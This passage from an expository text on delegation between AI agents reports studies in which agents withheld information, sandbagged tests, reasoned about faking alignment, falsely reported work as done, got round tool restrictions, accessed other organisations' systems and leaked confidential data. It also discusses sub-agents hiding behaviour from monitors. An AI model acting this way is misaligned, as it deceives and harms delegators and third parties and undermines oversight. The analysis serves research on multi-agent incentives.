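Some agents fail to help even when helping takes no effort and they have no rival offer or other reason to refuse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with ten copies of the same model in a 20-round game. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four of the 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request as many pieces as they liked, and an agent that sent a piece also kept it. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. An agent's own revenue came only from its own tasks, so it neither gained nor lost by sending information to others.

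A simple program completed 204 tasks by always requesting, sending and submitting as soon as it could. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.9% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64.7%, and OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50.4%. OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only 16.9%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate link.

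One experiment automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate willingness from ability. When the system granted every request automatically, o3 reached 94.9% of the maximum, so it was able to ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It reached 86.4% when it only had to answer requests and 25.6% when it had to make them and submit the tasks.

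The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. It scored only 17.2% when the system made the requests, which Yadav and colleagues read as a failure to cooperate. But in ordinary play it answered 94.6% of requests truthfully. An agent unwilling to share information would presumably have withheld it there too, so the stream of automatic requests may have confused it.

Yadav and colleagues also read 8,807 of the private thoughts that the agents wrote before acting, and found that poorly performing models explicitly chose not to cooperate for strategic reasons, not because they misunderstood the game. The researchers admit, though, that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it. They suspect that some models have competitive aims, since these agents withheld information that they could have shared to help others without losing anything themselves. These aims plausibly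 come from training, because neither the instructions nor the payoffs favoured withholding information, but the experiment doesn't trace the aims to any part of the training. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Ordinary training can give a model an unwanted aim. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward misspecification, in which the designers' stated objective leaves out something they care about, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the designers intended. Suppose B's developers trained it with an automatic score for fluent translations. B might learn to smooth over an ambiguous clause that a careful translator would flag. It would do this for every customer, without aiming to harm A.

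Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on capability or safety tests, reasoned about pretending to share their trainers' aims, and recognised when someone was testing them. They stress that these were controlled settings. The experiments concern models and their evaluators, so they don't show that a delegatee would hold back on work for another agent. But if B could tell a trial job from a real one, A would learn less from giving it a trial.

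### False reports of completion

A delegatee that hasn't done the work may still report that it has. In one negotiation recorded by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent responsible for the terms reported "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its team found no approval record where one should have been. In other runs, agents handling customer records marked items as pending and said a tool had returned nothing, though they hadn't yet used it. An agent preparing an antitrust document listed an expert's report and a data file as "not provided" without asking the agents in its directory that had them.

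Each of these agents gave a false account of its work, though not necessarily deliberately. An agent may lose track of which steps it has completed, or treat a plan as something it has already done. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outside observer can't distinguish a mistaken "not provided" from a deliberate deception without logs of the agent's actions. Their audits found frequent false claims of filing in a set of 180 negotiation runs, but the paper gives no rate. The study as a whole shows which failures occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

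A false report can hurt the delegator more than the missing work does. Suppose A has paid B the fee of 30 and B has done nothing by Wednesday. If B admits this while A still has time to translate the contract itself, A ends with 10, its usual 40 minus the lost fee. If B reports that everything is on schedule, A waits until Friday and ends with −80. The false report leaves A 90 worse off whether B was lying or confused. The cause matters for what A does next, because a better log might fix confusion, but a dishonest agent needs checks it can't influence.

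### Too much help and too little resistance

A delegatee can also go wrong by trying to serve the delegator better than the delegator asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help by comparing what the delegatee does with what the delegator requested. Suppose A asks B to translate the main contract clause by clause, using A's glossary:

| Level of help | What the delegatee does | What B might do |
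|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the delegator asked | Translates the contract with A's glossary |
| Over-help | More than the delegator asked, within the same plan | Also translates the appendices |
| Critical help | Achieves the requested result in a different way | Uses a standard legal glossary instead of A's |
| Critical over-help | Does more and also changes the plan | Translates the appendices too, with the standard glossary |
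| Hyper-critical help | Serves a different goal or interest of the delegator | Decides that A really needs a customs form and prepares that instead |

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disagreements collaborative conflicts, because B departs from the request to help A. They set aside cases where B pursues its own goals. Most collaborative conflicts end quickly, since a delegator that hires an intelligent agent usually expects some initiative and will accept it. A may still object for practical reasons. It might already have hired another agent to translate the appendices, or its lawyers might be using its glossary for the rest of the correspondence. It might also know that the customs form won't get the shipment released. B might also have made a good change that it had no authority to make, which is a common source of trouble in organisations.

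Over-helping is hard to prevent with incentives because the delegatee is already trying to help. It is also hard to prevent with stricter instructions, because a delegatee that follows A's glossary exactly will reproduce any errors in it. A can reduce the risk by telling B why it wants the translation and which parts B may change.

Exceeding the authorised scope is more serious. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents get round restrictions when they couldn't reach a goal with the tools they had. Some weren't supposed to browse the web but reached web services by other routes. The researchers also cite recent incidents, such as one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents got into other organisations' systems without permission while pursuing their tasks. Such agents may be entirely willing to do the task. In the formula for the degree of trust, greater persistence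 always increases trust in the delegatee, but a very persistent agent may also be more likely to break a rule that stands in its way.

In some of the runs, price ceilings and approval requirements also disappeared or changed when an agent passed on part of its task, and the receiving agent then did things that nobody had authorised. Agents also gave away information. In a dispute over a service failure, a supplier's agent revealed the confidential cause of the failure to argue for a smaller refund. The $24,000 settlement passed all ten checks of the result, but the supplier's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

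An agent that never questions its instructions causes different problems. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations for the instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that safety filters and system instructions define this zone in current AI systems, and that a model will usually comply with anything that doesn't clearly break a rule. Models also tend to please whoever instructs them, which can make a delegatee less likely to object even to a request that doesn't make sense.

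This matters most when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose A asks B to send the carrier "everything relevant" to the shipment, and B passes the request to a third agent, C, which has access to A's files. C sends the carrier notes from those files on the highest price A would pay. The request broke no safety rule and each agent did as it was told, but any of them could have asked what "relevant" meant.

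Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should recognise when a request that looks acceptable is ambiguous enough to justify questioning the delegator or asking a person. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". The proposal is untested, and agents would have to apply it selectively. An agent that queried every instruction would miss deadlines, and the delegator would gain little from delegating to it.

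### Unwillingness or error

Many failures that look like unwillingness may come from how people built the system. *ToMAS* (2026) reports on an earlier analysis of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building teams of AI agents, which traced most failures to poor specifications and coordination rather than to weaknesses in the underlying models. One category of failure, "inter-agent misalignment", covers agents that fail to keep track of one another's roles, knowledge or intentions, which can happen even when the agents share a goal. According to *ToMAS*, clearer role descriptions reduce design failures but don't eliminate this kind of misalignment.

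*Global Coherence* (2026) sets out exact conditions under which a team can fail even though every agent is right given the information it has. The predicted failures appeared in its experiments. Changing how the models reasoned didn't remove them, but making the system keep the missing information did. For example, two translation agents might each choose a good term for the same legal concept but produce an inconsistent contract because neither knows the other's choice. A shared glossary would help, but paying the agents more wouldn't.

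Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), by contrast, argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a supervisor agent dividing a job among sub-agents faces the same two difficulties as an employer: it knows less than its sub-agents do, and their goals may differ from its own. Each sub-agent sees instructions, documents and tool results that the supervisor doesn't. The supervisor could in theory ask to see everything, but models can only take in a limited amount of text at once and tend to lose information in long texts. A supervisor that checked every step would also have little reason to delegate.

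Rauba and colleagues argue that a sub-agent may have different goals from the agent that delegates to it, based on experiments in which models acted against their instructions, sometimes by deceiving people or leaking information. If the sub-agent also has private information and some awareness of when others are watching it, they argue, hiding its behaviour is a rational response to imperfect monitoring. It might slack or pursue its own goal now, which is hidden action. Or it might behave well until it has gained more trust and access, which hides what kind of agent it is.

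This argument is better supported on unequal information than on conflicting goals. Anyone who has built a system with several agents can see that the supervisor lacks some of the information its sub-agents have. But much of the evidence for conflicting goals comes from simulations in which the principal was a person and the model faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with its instructions. Rauba and colleagues present one model deceiving another as a future possibility, and they report no experiments of their own. They also defend the assumption that AI agents maximise their own payoffs, arguing that developers train them to optimise an objective. Malenfant's results fit this assumption for Sol and Nemotron but not for Fable. Fable understood its payoffs, but when its partner was scripted, it still queried in nearly every decision where querying left it worse off.

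Ownership explains part of the disagreement. When one company runs all the agents and gives them a common goal, poor design is a more likely explanation for a failure than unwillingness, and usually easier to test. The earlier analyses mostly studied such teams, so they can't show how rare unwillingness is among agents with different owners. But agents with different owners can also fail for reasons other than motive. In the runs recorded by Shekkizhar and colleagues, whether an agent contacted other agents depended heavily on whether its instructions mentioned that those agents had the missing documents. Agents often didn't ask for help that was readily available.

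Some failures have several causes at once, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a single failure to have more than one label. For example, B might misread A's deadline and then not ask about it because asking takes effort and only A would benefit.

A delegator can sometimes find out why an agent failed by seeing which remedy helps. Yadav and colleagues roughly doubled the performance of models that had done poorly at the task itself by giving them explicit rules for what to request, send and submit. Models that had withheld information improved when the sender received a small bonus for each truthful answer. This suggests that the first group was limited by ability and the second by willingness, even though every team consisted of copies of one model with the same instruction to cooperate. The test isn't conclusive, because a bonus for sending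 information also makes it clearer that sending is part of the job.

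## Contracts that pay for results

In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, a small bonus for each truthful answer made reluctant models share more. Payment can make an agent more willing, but its effect depends on what the delegator pays for. A delegator that pays for effort it can't see may pay a lot for a poor result.

### Paying by the token

Providers of language models commonly charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. This resembles paying a translator by the hour. Suppose A pays B an amount p for each token, and each token costs B an amount c to produce. A job of x tokens then earns B

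(p − c)x

The quality of the translation doesn't appear in this expression. If p is higher than c, B earns more with every extra token, whether or not A needs it. B also earns more per token by secretly running a cheaper model than the one A is paying for. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that a provider can easily do this because it runs the model on its own side. A can see from the token count on the bill how much text B claims to have processed, but can learn very little from it about how well B translated the text.

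### Two conditions for a contract

Now suppose A pays only for a correct translation. For B to work carefully, the contract has to meet two conditions:

- B accepts it, which means that careful work leaves B at least as well off as refusing the job.
- Careful work is B's best choice, so careless work or no work at all wouldn't earn it more.

Economists call the first condition participation and the second incentive compatibility. As before, careful work costs B 20 and careless work costs it 10. Suppose careful work gives a correct translation 95% of the time, careless work does so half the time, and B has no other customers waiting. If A pays a fee w only for a correct translation, B earns 0.95w − 20 on average from careful work and 0.5w − 10 from careless work. Careful work covers its cost once the fee reaches about 21.1, but B earns more from careless work until the fee reaches about 22.2.

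The original fee of 30 is therefore high enough, as long as A pays it only after receiving a correct translation. B then averages 8.5 from careful work, 5 from careless work and 0 from doing nothing.

The second condition has a simple general form when B chooses between careful and careless work:

fee ≥ extra cost of careful work ÷ extra chance of earning the fee

This can make careful work expensive. If careless work came out right 80% of the time, the fee would have to be 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 66.7. Hiring B would then be worth only about 29.2 to A, less than the 40 it gets by translating the contract itself. A would do better to offer 12.5, accept careless work and average 60. A settles for careless work here only because it can't tell how carefully B worked until the result arrives. If it could, it could pay 20 for careful work and average 72.5.

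### A share of the output

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a delegatee that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend on the task. The delegator can't see these choices, only the quality of the output. It uses a linear contract, which pays the delegatee a share α of the output's value. Sreenivas and Larson assume that every extra point of quality is worth the same to the delegator, so they can also measure payments and costs in points of quality.

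If the delegatee spends x tokens, the quality is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest quality the model can reach and k describes how quickly it gets there. The first tokens help most, and later ones add less and less. The rest of the model follows in a few steps:

1. The delegatee's profit is αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx, where c is the cost of a token.
2. The first token adds quality at a rate of Mk, of which the delegatee receives αMk. Starting work is worthwhile only if this exceeds c, so the share has to be above an activation threshold, τ = c/(Mk).
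3. Above the threshold, the delegatee adds tokens until the next one would bring in no more than it costs. This happens when αMke^(−kx) = c, which gives a best token budget of x* = (1/k) ln(α/τ).
4. With this budget, quality is M(1 − τ/α) and the delegatee's profit is M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)].
5. The delegatee works out this profit for each model and uses the more profitable one. If the cheaper model has the lower activation threshold, it wins at low shares. The better model may overtake it at a higher share, the switching threshold θ, which generally has to be found numerically.
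6. The delegator keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). For a given model this is highest at α = √τ, where the gain from better work just balances the cost of giving away a larger share.

The delegator can't always use the share from the last step, because the delegatee might respond to it by using the other model. To get the better model, the delegator has to offer the higher of √τ for that model and θ. It then compares what it would keep with the most it could keep if the delegatee used the cheaper model.

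Suppose the cheap model has M = 60 and τ = 0.04, and the better one has M = 90 and τ = 0.09. The delegator's preferred share is √0.04 = 0.20 for the cheap model and √0.09 = 0.30 for the better one. At a share of 0.30, however, the delegatee earns about 10.8 with the cheap model and 9.1 with the better one. It switches to the better model only when the share reaches about 0.416.

| Share offered | Model used | Quality | Delegatee's profit | Delegator keeps |
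|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Cheap | 48.0 | 5.7 | 38.4 |
| 0.30 | Cheap | 52.0 | 10.8 | 36.4 |
| 0.30, if the delegator could insist on the better model | Better | 63.0 | 9.1 | 44.1 |
| 0.416 | Better | 70.5 | 16.9 | 41.2 |

The delegator's best offer is a share of 0.416, or very slightly more to break the tie. That is 0.116 more than it would offer if it could see which model did the work, and it leaves the delegator with 2.9 less. The larger share also makes the delegatee use more tokens, which raises quality from 63 to 70.5. The delegatee gains 7.8, more than the delegator loses.

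The example also shows why token count is a poor measure of work. If k is 0.005 for both models, a delegatee at the switching threshold would use about 468 tokens with the cheap model and 306 with the better one. Quality rises from 54 to 70.5 while the token count falls by about a third.

In economics, a delegatee's rent is what it earns beyond the minimum it would accept for the job. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a forum essay, explains that the size of the rent depends on the delegatee's private information, the kind of task, how accurately the delegator can estimate the value produced, and competition. More complex tasks tend to leave larger rents. But competition won't necessarily let a delegator pay less. Another delegatee with the same two models might accept a share of 0.30, but at that share it would use the cheap model.

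A pair of models has no switching threshold if the better model also has the lower activation threshold, because the delegatee then uses that model at every share large enough to get any work done. With three or more models, Sreenivas and Larson show that a rising share can make the delegatee jump from the weakest to the strongest without using any in between. A delegator therefore can't assume that a moderate payment will buy a moderately good model.

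### Tests with real language models

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their quality curve to six small open-weight models, using 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. The curve fitted well once they allowed for "burn-in", the tokens a model spends before it produces any correct answers. On MATH, burn-in was 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model and about 1,000 for the two DeepSeek models. A delegatee has to pay for these tokens before it earns anything, which can raise the share it needs.

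They then replaced the theoretical delegatee with a learning algorithm that tried different models and token budgets and kept track of what each earned. It trained for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions at randomly chosen shares. For the pairs that appeared in both tests and had a switching threshold, the results were:

| Cheaper and better model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
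|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

The learned thresholds are within about 16% of the predictions. In the remaining pairings where the theory predicted that one model would always win, the algorithm always chose that model. The right share can differ greatly between tasks, even for the same two models at the same prices. The theory predicted that the larger DeepSeek model would need a share of 0.731 on MATH but only 0.309 on MMLU-Pro, where its advantage over the smaller one was proportionally much greater.

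A second algorithm, acting as the delegator, tried 21 different shares over 3,000 rounds against a delegatee that had finished learning, and settled on one close to the share the theory recommends. Two such agents could therefore find a good contract by trial and error if they dealt with each other thousands of times. A delegator with only one shipping contract to translate would need another source for its estimates.

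These tests are weaker evidence of how often delegatees would switch models in practice. Sreenivas and Larson mostly set the better model's price within the range where switching would occur, so the thresholds don't reflect market prices. The learning algorithm is also designed to maximise profit. When they replaced it with three larger language models told to maximise profit, all three used the better model more often as the share rose. Two of them used it too often at low shares, and all three used fewer tokens than they should have. So a language model told to make money can respond to a contract roughly correctly, but less precisely than the theory assumes.

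The theory also assumes that the delegator knows the delegatee's costs. Saig and colleagues design contracts that get a provider to use the best of several models even when the delegator doesn't know what each costs to run. The simplest pays a fixed amount if the text passes a quality test and nothing if it fails. In their tests, designing contracts without knowing the costs made them only marginally more expensive. This helps a delegator that can't inspect another company's computing bills.

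Language models may also have to choose contracts themselves. Malenfant cites an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025), *The AI Agent's Dilemma*, in which language models acted as delegators and chose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts. In experiments with people, a trust contract typically offers a fixed wage and asks for effort in return, while a bonus contract adds a reward that the delegator announces but doesn't have to pay. The delegatee must then also rely on the delegator's willingness to pay it.

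Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) gave human principals a similar choice among revenue-sharing, bonus and trust contracts. They describe earlier work in which principals understood the incentive problem and designed contracts to address it, but many offered a larger share than the theory predicted, apparently out of fairness. A high offer from an AI delegator could easily be misread as fairness too. In the worked example, the delegator has to offer 0.416 to get the better model when it can't see which one the delegatee uses, even though that offer looks generous beside 0.30.

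### What the delegatee can afford to lose

Contracts become cheaper for the delegator if it can also charge the delegatee for failure. In the case where careless translations are correct 80% of the time, A could pay B about 23.3 for a correct translation and charge it about 43.3 for an incorrect one. B would still be 66.7 better off with a correct translation than an incorrect one, which is enough to make careful work its best choice. But B would now just break even, and A would average 72.5, as much as if it could watch B work.

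This arrangement requires B to have 43.3 to lose. Under limited liability, A can't collect more than B owns or has deposited, and each unit of shortfall reduces A's average payoff by one unit. If B can lose at most 20, careful work is worth about 49.2 to A, less than the 60 A would get by buying careless work for 12.5. Careful work becomes the better purchase only if B has at least about 31 at stake.

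The same limit applies to linear contracts. Sreenivas and Larson show that without it, the delegator could sell the whole task to the delegatee, which would pay a fee in advance and keep the full value of the output. The delegatee would then bear the full cost of every token and receive everything the token adds, so its own best choice would also be best for the pair. In the worked example, it would use the better model, reach a quality of 81.9 and pay up to 62.4 for the job. The delegator could collect the full 62.4, compared with the 41.2 it keeps otherwise. If the delegatee can't pay in advance, the best contract is again the ordinary share of 0.416.

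Charging B for failure has a drawback even when B can afford it. B might fail because A sent a damaged file or gave it the wrong password. If B has to pay for such failures, it will want a higher fee or will turn down work that depends heavily on A.

### Results that are hard to measure

Paying for results works only as well as the results can be measured. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a mistake in a translation may go unnoticed until the shipment is in dispute. Suppose careless work is correct half the time, as in the first example, but A's test also passes 40% of incorrect translations. Careful work then earns the fee 97% of the time and careless work 70% of the time, so the fee needed to induce careful work rises from 22.2 to about 37. If A's test passed every translation, no fee would be high enough, because careless work would earn it as often as careful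 work.

Better measurement costs money. Sreenivas and Larson find that a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the delegator's best share, but it may mean the whole job is no longer worth delegating. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) propose starting with a cheap, rough signal and paying for a detailed evaluation only in some cases. They report savings over non-adaptive contracts on question-answering and code-generation data.

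A measure can also change what the delegatee does. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts, strong rewards for the parts that are easy to measure draw effort away from the others. A might get a better translation by reducing a bonus for fluency, or removing it.

The worst measure to base payment on is the delegatee's own report. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) simulated an agent that handled 3,000 tasks and could falsely claim success. A bonus of half the task's value for every claimed success barely changed the true success rate, which was 54.4% without the bonus and 54.7% with it. A third of the claims were false in both cases. But the delegator went from a net gain of 5,269 units to a loss of 3,166, because it paid the bonus on every claim.

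Checking the claims before paying helped, but not enough to justify the bonus. Success rose to 63.2% and false claims fell to 14.8%, but the delegator still lost 766. The delegator did better than with no bonus only in a version that also matched models, permissions and checks to each task and reviewed the agent's record. The simulation shows that a bonus can improve the work and still cost the delegator more than the improvement is worth, but it can't show how a real agent would behave, because Su chose the rules by which the simulated agent responded to rewards.

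### Whether the payment reaches the agent

B's owner receives the fee, and the language model that does the translating may have no use for money. This matters less for Sreenivas and Larson's model than it might seem, because the owner can decide which language model to run and how many tokens it may use. If better translations earn the owner more, the owner has a reason to pay for a better language model.

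Payment has less direct influence over the choices B makes during the task, such as whether to reread a difficult clause. B's owner can influence these choices through instructions or training, but Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, since neither can cover every situation. The effect of A's payment therefore depends on a second arrangement, between B's owner and B, that may work badly. The owner could lose money on careless translations for months before learning how to prevent them.

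A delegator might try to influence the agent by mentioning rewards in its request. Su tested this in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. Persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on verified success (p = 0.62). A test of this size could have missed a small effect, and an agent that was already trying had little room to improve.

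Giving the models more resources did raise success on the hardest group of tasks, from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Successes per unit of cost therefore fell; they would have risen only if fewer than about 21% of the tasks had succeeded before. Su treats an allocation of resources as an incentive when it depends on the agent's record and affects its choices. But extra computing power can make a perfectly willing agent more successful, so this result is better evidence about ability than about willingness.

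Other studies disagree about how much language models respond to payoffs. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models behaved much like the agents in economics textbooks, and some of the models in Malenfant's game followed their private payoffs closely. But Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that unmodified models cooperated more than their payoffs justified and responded only weakly to incentives in standard economic games. They also trained models to follow explicit preferences, including pure self-interest. An owner could therefore train its agent to respond more to payment, but a purely self-interested agent would no longer do the unpaid work that the original model might have done.

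## Promises, commitments and the price of withdrawing

If A pays only for a correct translation, B has a reason to finish the job. But A has to make plans well before Friday, including whether to start its own translation, and it can't tell from the fee whether B will stay until the end. In the original example, A put B's will-do at 0.72 and would hire B only if that figure rose to about 0.89. An agreement might raise it that far, depending on what B risks by breaking it.

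### Announcing, bidding and awarding

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a protocol in which agents bid for tasks that a delegator announces. Each announcement briefly describes the task and gives the eligibility criteria, the information a bid should contain and the deadline for bids. Only idle agents bid, after ranking the announcements they have received. The delegator can award the contract as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid. The delegatee reports the result when it finishes, and sometimes sends interim reports.

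Smith demonstrated the procedure in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Processing computers announced that they needed signal data from a certain area, and each sensor waited until just before the deadline, then bid to the nearest computer. The processing computers selected for an even spread of sensors over the area, while the sensors selected for short connections. Because both sides had a choice, neither needed information about the other's criteria.

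If nobody bids, the delegator can ask the other agents to say immediately whether they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. These answers correspond roughly to a lack of opportunity, ability and willingness. The delegator can wait for busy agents or loosen the requirements for ineligible ones. If the agents prefer other tasks, it can announce the task again later.

All of this depends on honest answers. In Smith's system bids are binding, so an agent that wins two contracts must queue them and do both. It can refuse only contracts it didn't bid for. But the delegator can cancel a contract at any time, and the delegatee then stops work. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that this worked because Smith's agents were not self-interested and didn't mind losing their effort without compensation. A translation company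 would mind, and its agent might also bid on every job, exaggerate its skill and complete only the jobs that paid best, since the protocol has no penalty for breaking a binding bid.

### What a promise tells the delegator

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 for systems whose parts nobody can fully control. He had developed CFEngine, software that used autonomous agents to maintain computers in data centres. Burgess gives the theory's basic rule in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026): "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." B can promise to translate the contract, but it can't promise that another company's agent will proofread the translation. It can promise to deliver a proofread translation only if the proofreader does its part, and it can tell A that it has arranged for this help.

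A promise also has no effect until the other agent accepts it, and then it covers only what the offer and the acceptance have in common. If B offers to deliver on Wednesday or Thursday and A can receive files on Thursday or Friday, they have agreed to a Thursday delivery.

Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, define a promise as an apparent intention that an agent has made known to others. The word "apparent" matters because B's message that A will have the translation by Friday could mean several things:

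- B intends to deliver it and has settled on doing so.
- B intends to deliver it at the moment but may easily change its mind.
- B has no plan either way.
- B has decided to do something incompatible, such as spending the whole week on another customer's job.
- B's message is plainly false, perhaps because it has already told everyone that it is shutting down on Thursday.

A would notice the last case, but the message may look the same in the other four. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) therefore treats a promise as neither a guarantee nor an obligation. It defines intent as a persistent bias in an agent's behaviour, so A could learn more about B's intent from a long record of what B does than from the promise itself.

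Each agent also judges for itself whether another has kept a promise. B may consider the job done when it sends a readable translation, while A may disagree because B ignored A's glossary. Bergstra and Burgess count a promise as kept in absolute terms only if every agent that knew of it agrees that it was kept. They count it as broken only if, from any reasonable point of view, the agent that made it has not kept it and certainly never will. By these definitions, B's promise is neither kept nor broken while A and B dispute the translation. They can avoid some disputes by agreeing beforehand on a test that the translation must pass.

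Burgess concludes from the agents' autonomy that the agent receiving a promise has the final say over what it does with the result, and also bears the risk that no result arrives. He calls this the Downstream Principle. It implies that A should plan for the possibility that B fails, for instance by hiring a second translator. This is sensible engineering advice, but it can be expensive. Suppose A hires two agents for 30 each, both paid in advance, and each has an independent 0.65 chance of success. The chance of at least one usable translation is about 0.88, but the plan is worth only 21.6 to A on average, compared with 17.5 if A hires one agent and 40 if A does the work itself. The principle also leaves B with little reason to keep its promise, apart from its future reputation with A and others.

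### Promises and obligations

Other researchers describe agreements as obligations. In Munindar Singh's account of social commitments, an agreement makes one agent the debtor and the other the creditor. If B agrees to translate a document for A, B owes A the translation whatever B privately intends, and the debt normally ends when B delivers the translation or A releases B from it. Bergstra and Burgess instead use "commitment" to mean an agent's own decision to stick to an intention, which it may never mention to anyone.

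Their main argument for starting from promises is that an obligation can't make an autonomous agent act. Even a lawgiver, they argue, would do better to get a promise from an agent and convince it to adopt the aim as its own. Obligations can also conflict, and logicians have found it hard to say what follows when they do. But if B makes a promise incompatible with an earlier one, other agents can simply treat the earlier one as withdrawn. Agents can also exchange promises without an authority that sets rules for everyone.

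Burgess goes further in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*. He treats a contract as a bundle of promises and argues that autonomous agents cannot trade binding obligations. But this confuses owing something with being unable to avoid providing it. A company that doesn't pay its bill still owes the money. An obligation is useful to A because it settles what B owes if B fails, such as a refund of the fee or compensation for the delayed shipment. In promise theory, a broken promise mainly lowers A's trust in B.

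The two accounts are closer than this dispute suggests. Bergstra and Burgess accept that promises can create obligations, and they list legal standing as an advantage of obligations. They deny only that a promise consists entirely of an obligation. When A decides whether to rely on B, it should treat B's promise as evidence of what B will do. If A knows little about B, that evidence is weak, and A has more reason to want an enforceable claim as well.

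### Paying to withdraw

An enforceable agreement can still be a bad one to keep. Suppose B expects to earn 10 from the translation, but another customer then offers it a job worth 50 after costs, more than the rival job in the earlier example. B can't do both jobs, and it would have to refund A's fee if it withdrew.

If B withdraws early, A still has time to translate the contract itself and ends with 40 instead of 70. If B withdraws too late for that, A misses the deadline and ends with −50. The withdrawal therefore costs A 30 early on and 120 later. B gains 40 by switching in either case, so an early switch leaves the pair 10 better off and a late one leaves them 80 worse off. A penalty equal to A's loss has these effects:

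| | B stays | B withdraws early | B withdraws late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's result before the penalty | 70 | 40 | −50 |
| B's result before the penalty | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Penalty B pays to A | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| A's final result | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B's final result | 10 | 20 | −70 |

B does best by leaving early if it can, and by staying once it is too late for A to do the work. A can plan on ending with 70 without predicting which offers B will receive, as long as B does careful work when it stays.

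The penalty has to change with time. If it were always 30, B would withdraw even at the last minute and A would end with −20. If it were always 120, B would turn down the better job on Monday, even though accepting it would have left the pair better off.

B must also be able to pay the penalty. Under limited liability, a deposit of 35 would not keep B from leaving late for this offer, because B would end with 15 by leaving and 10 by staying. A would end with −15 if B left. A deposit of 40 would be just enough to prevent this, but not if the offer were larger. A and B may also dispute the size of the penalty, because A knows its own losses better than B does and has a reason to exaggerate them. If they fix the amounts before starting, B can at least refuse the job when the penalties look too high.

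Contract law has a similar rule, called expectation damages, which lets a party break a contract if it pays the other party enough to leave it as well off as if the contract had been carried out. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) compare this rule with specific performance, under which a court can order a party to do what it agreed to do. Such an order would hold B to the translation even on Monday, unless A released it. Expectation damages are more common in practice, but earlier economists worried that they encourage too much investment. If A knows that B will compensate it for any failure, A may spend too much on preparations that are useless without the translation. Edlin and Reichelstein show that a suitable fixed-price contract can often prevent this, so the legal rule alone doesn't cause the problem.

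#### Penalties for both sides

In Sandholm and Lesser's leveled commitment contracts, either party can withdraw by paying a penalty that the contract specifies. The size of the penalties sets the level of commitment, which ranges from hardly binding when there is no penalty to fully binding when the penalties are so high that neither party would ever withdraw.

A and B could instead list the events that would release them, such as an urgent job for B's largest customer. Sandholm and Lesser argue that such contracts often fail because the parties may not foresee every relevant event, the list grows quickly if combinations of events matter, and one party may lie about events the other can't see. For example, A can't easily check whether B's largest customer really has an urgent job. If B must pay a penalty to leave, A doesn't need to check, because B will leave only if the other job is worth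 the penalty.

One of their examples shows how penalties can make an agreement possible. A delegator needs a job done, and the lowest price it will find elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The delegatee's best offer from another customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110. The delegator expects to pay 50 elsewhere, so it won't commit to paying more than that. The delegatee expects to earn 55 elsewhere, so it won't commit to accepting less. No fully binding contract therefore suits both.

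Suppose the delegator and delegatee agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the delegator withdraws and 20 if the delegatee does. Each later learns its own outside offer but not the other's, and the delegatee has to decide first whether to withdraw.

1. If the delegatee stays, the delegator leaves when it finds a price below 22.5, because that price plus the penalty is less than 52.5. The chance of this is 22.5%.
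2. The delegatee might seem to gain by leaving for any offer above 72.5. But if it stays, the delegator may leave instead, and the delegatee could then collect 30 and still take the other job. It therefore leaves only for offers above about 87.
3. Taking all the possibilities together, the delegator pays about 45.8 on average and the delegatee receives about 61.7. Both do better than they would have done without a contract.

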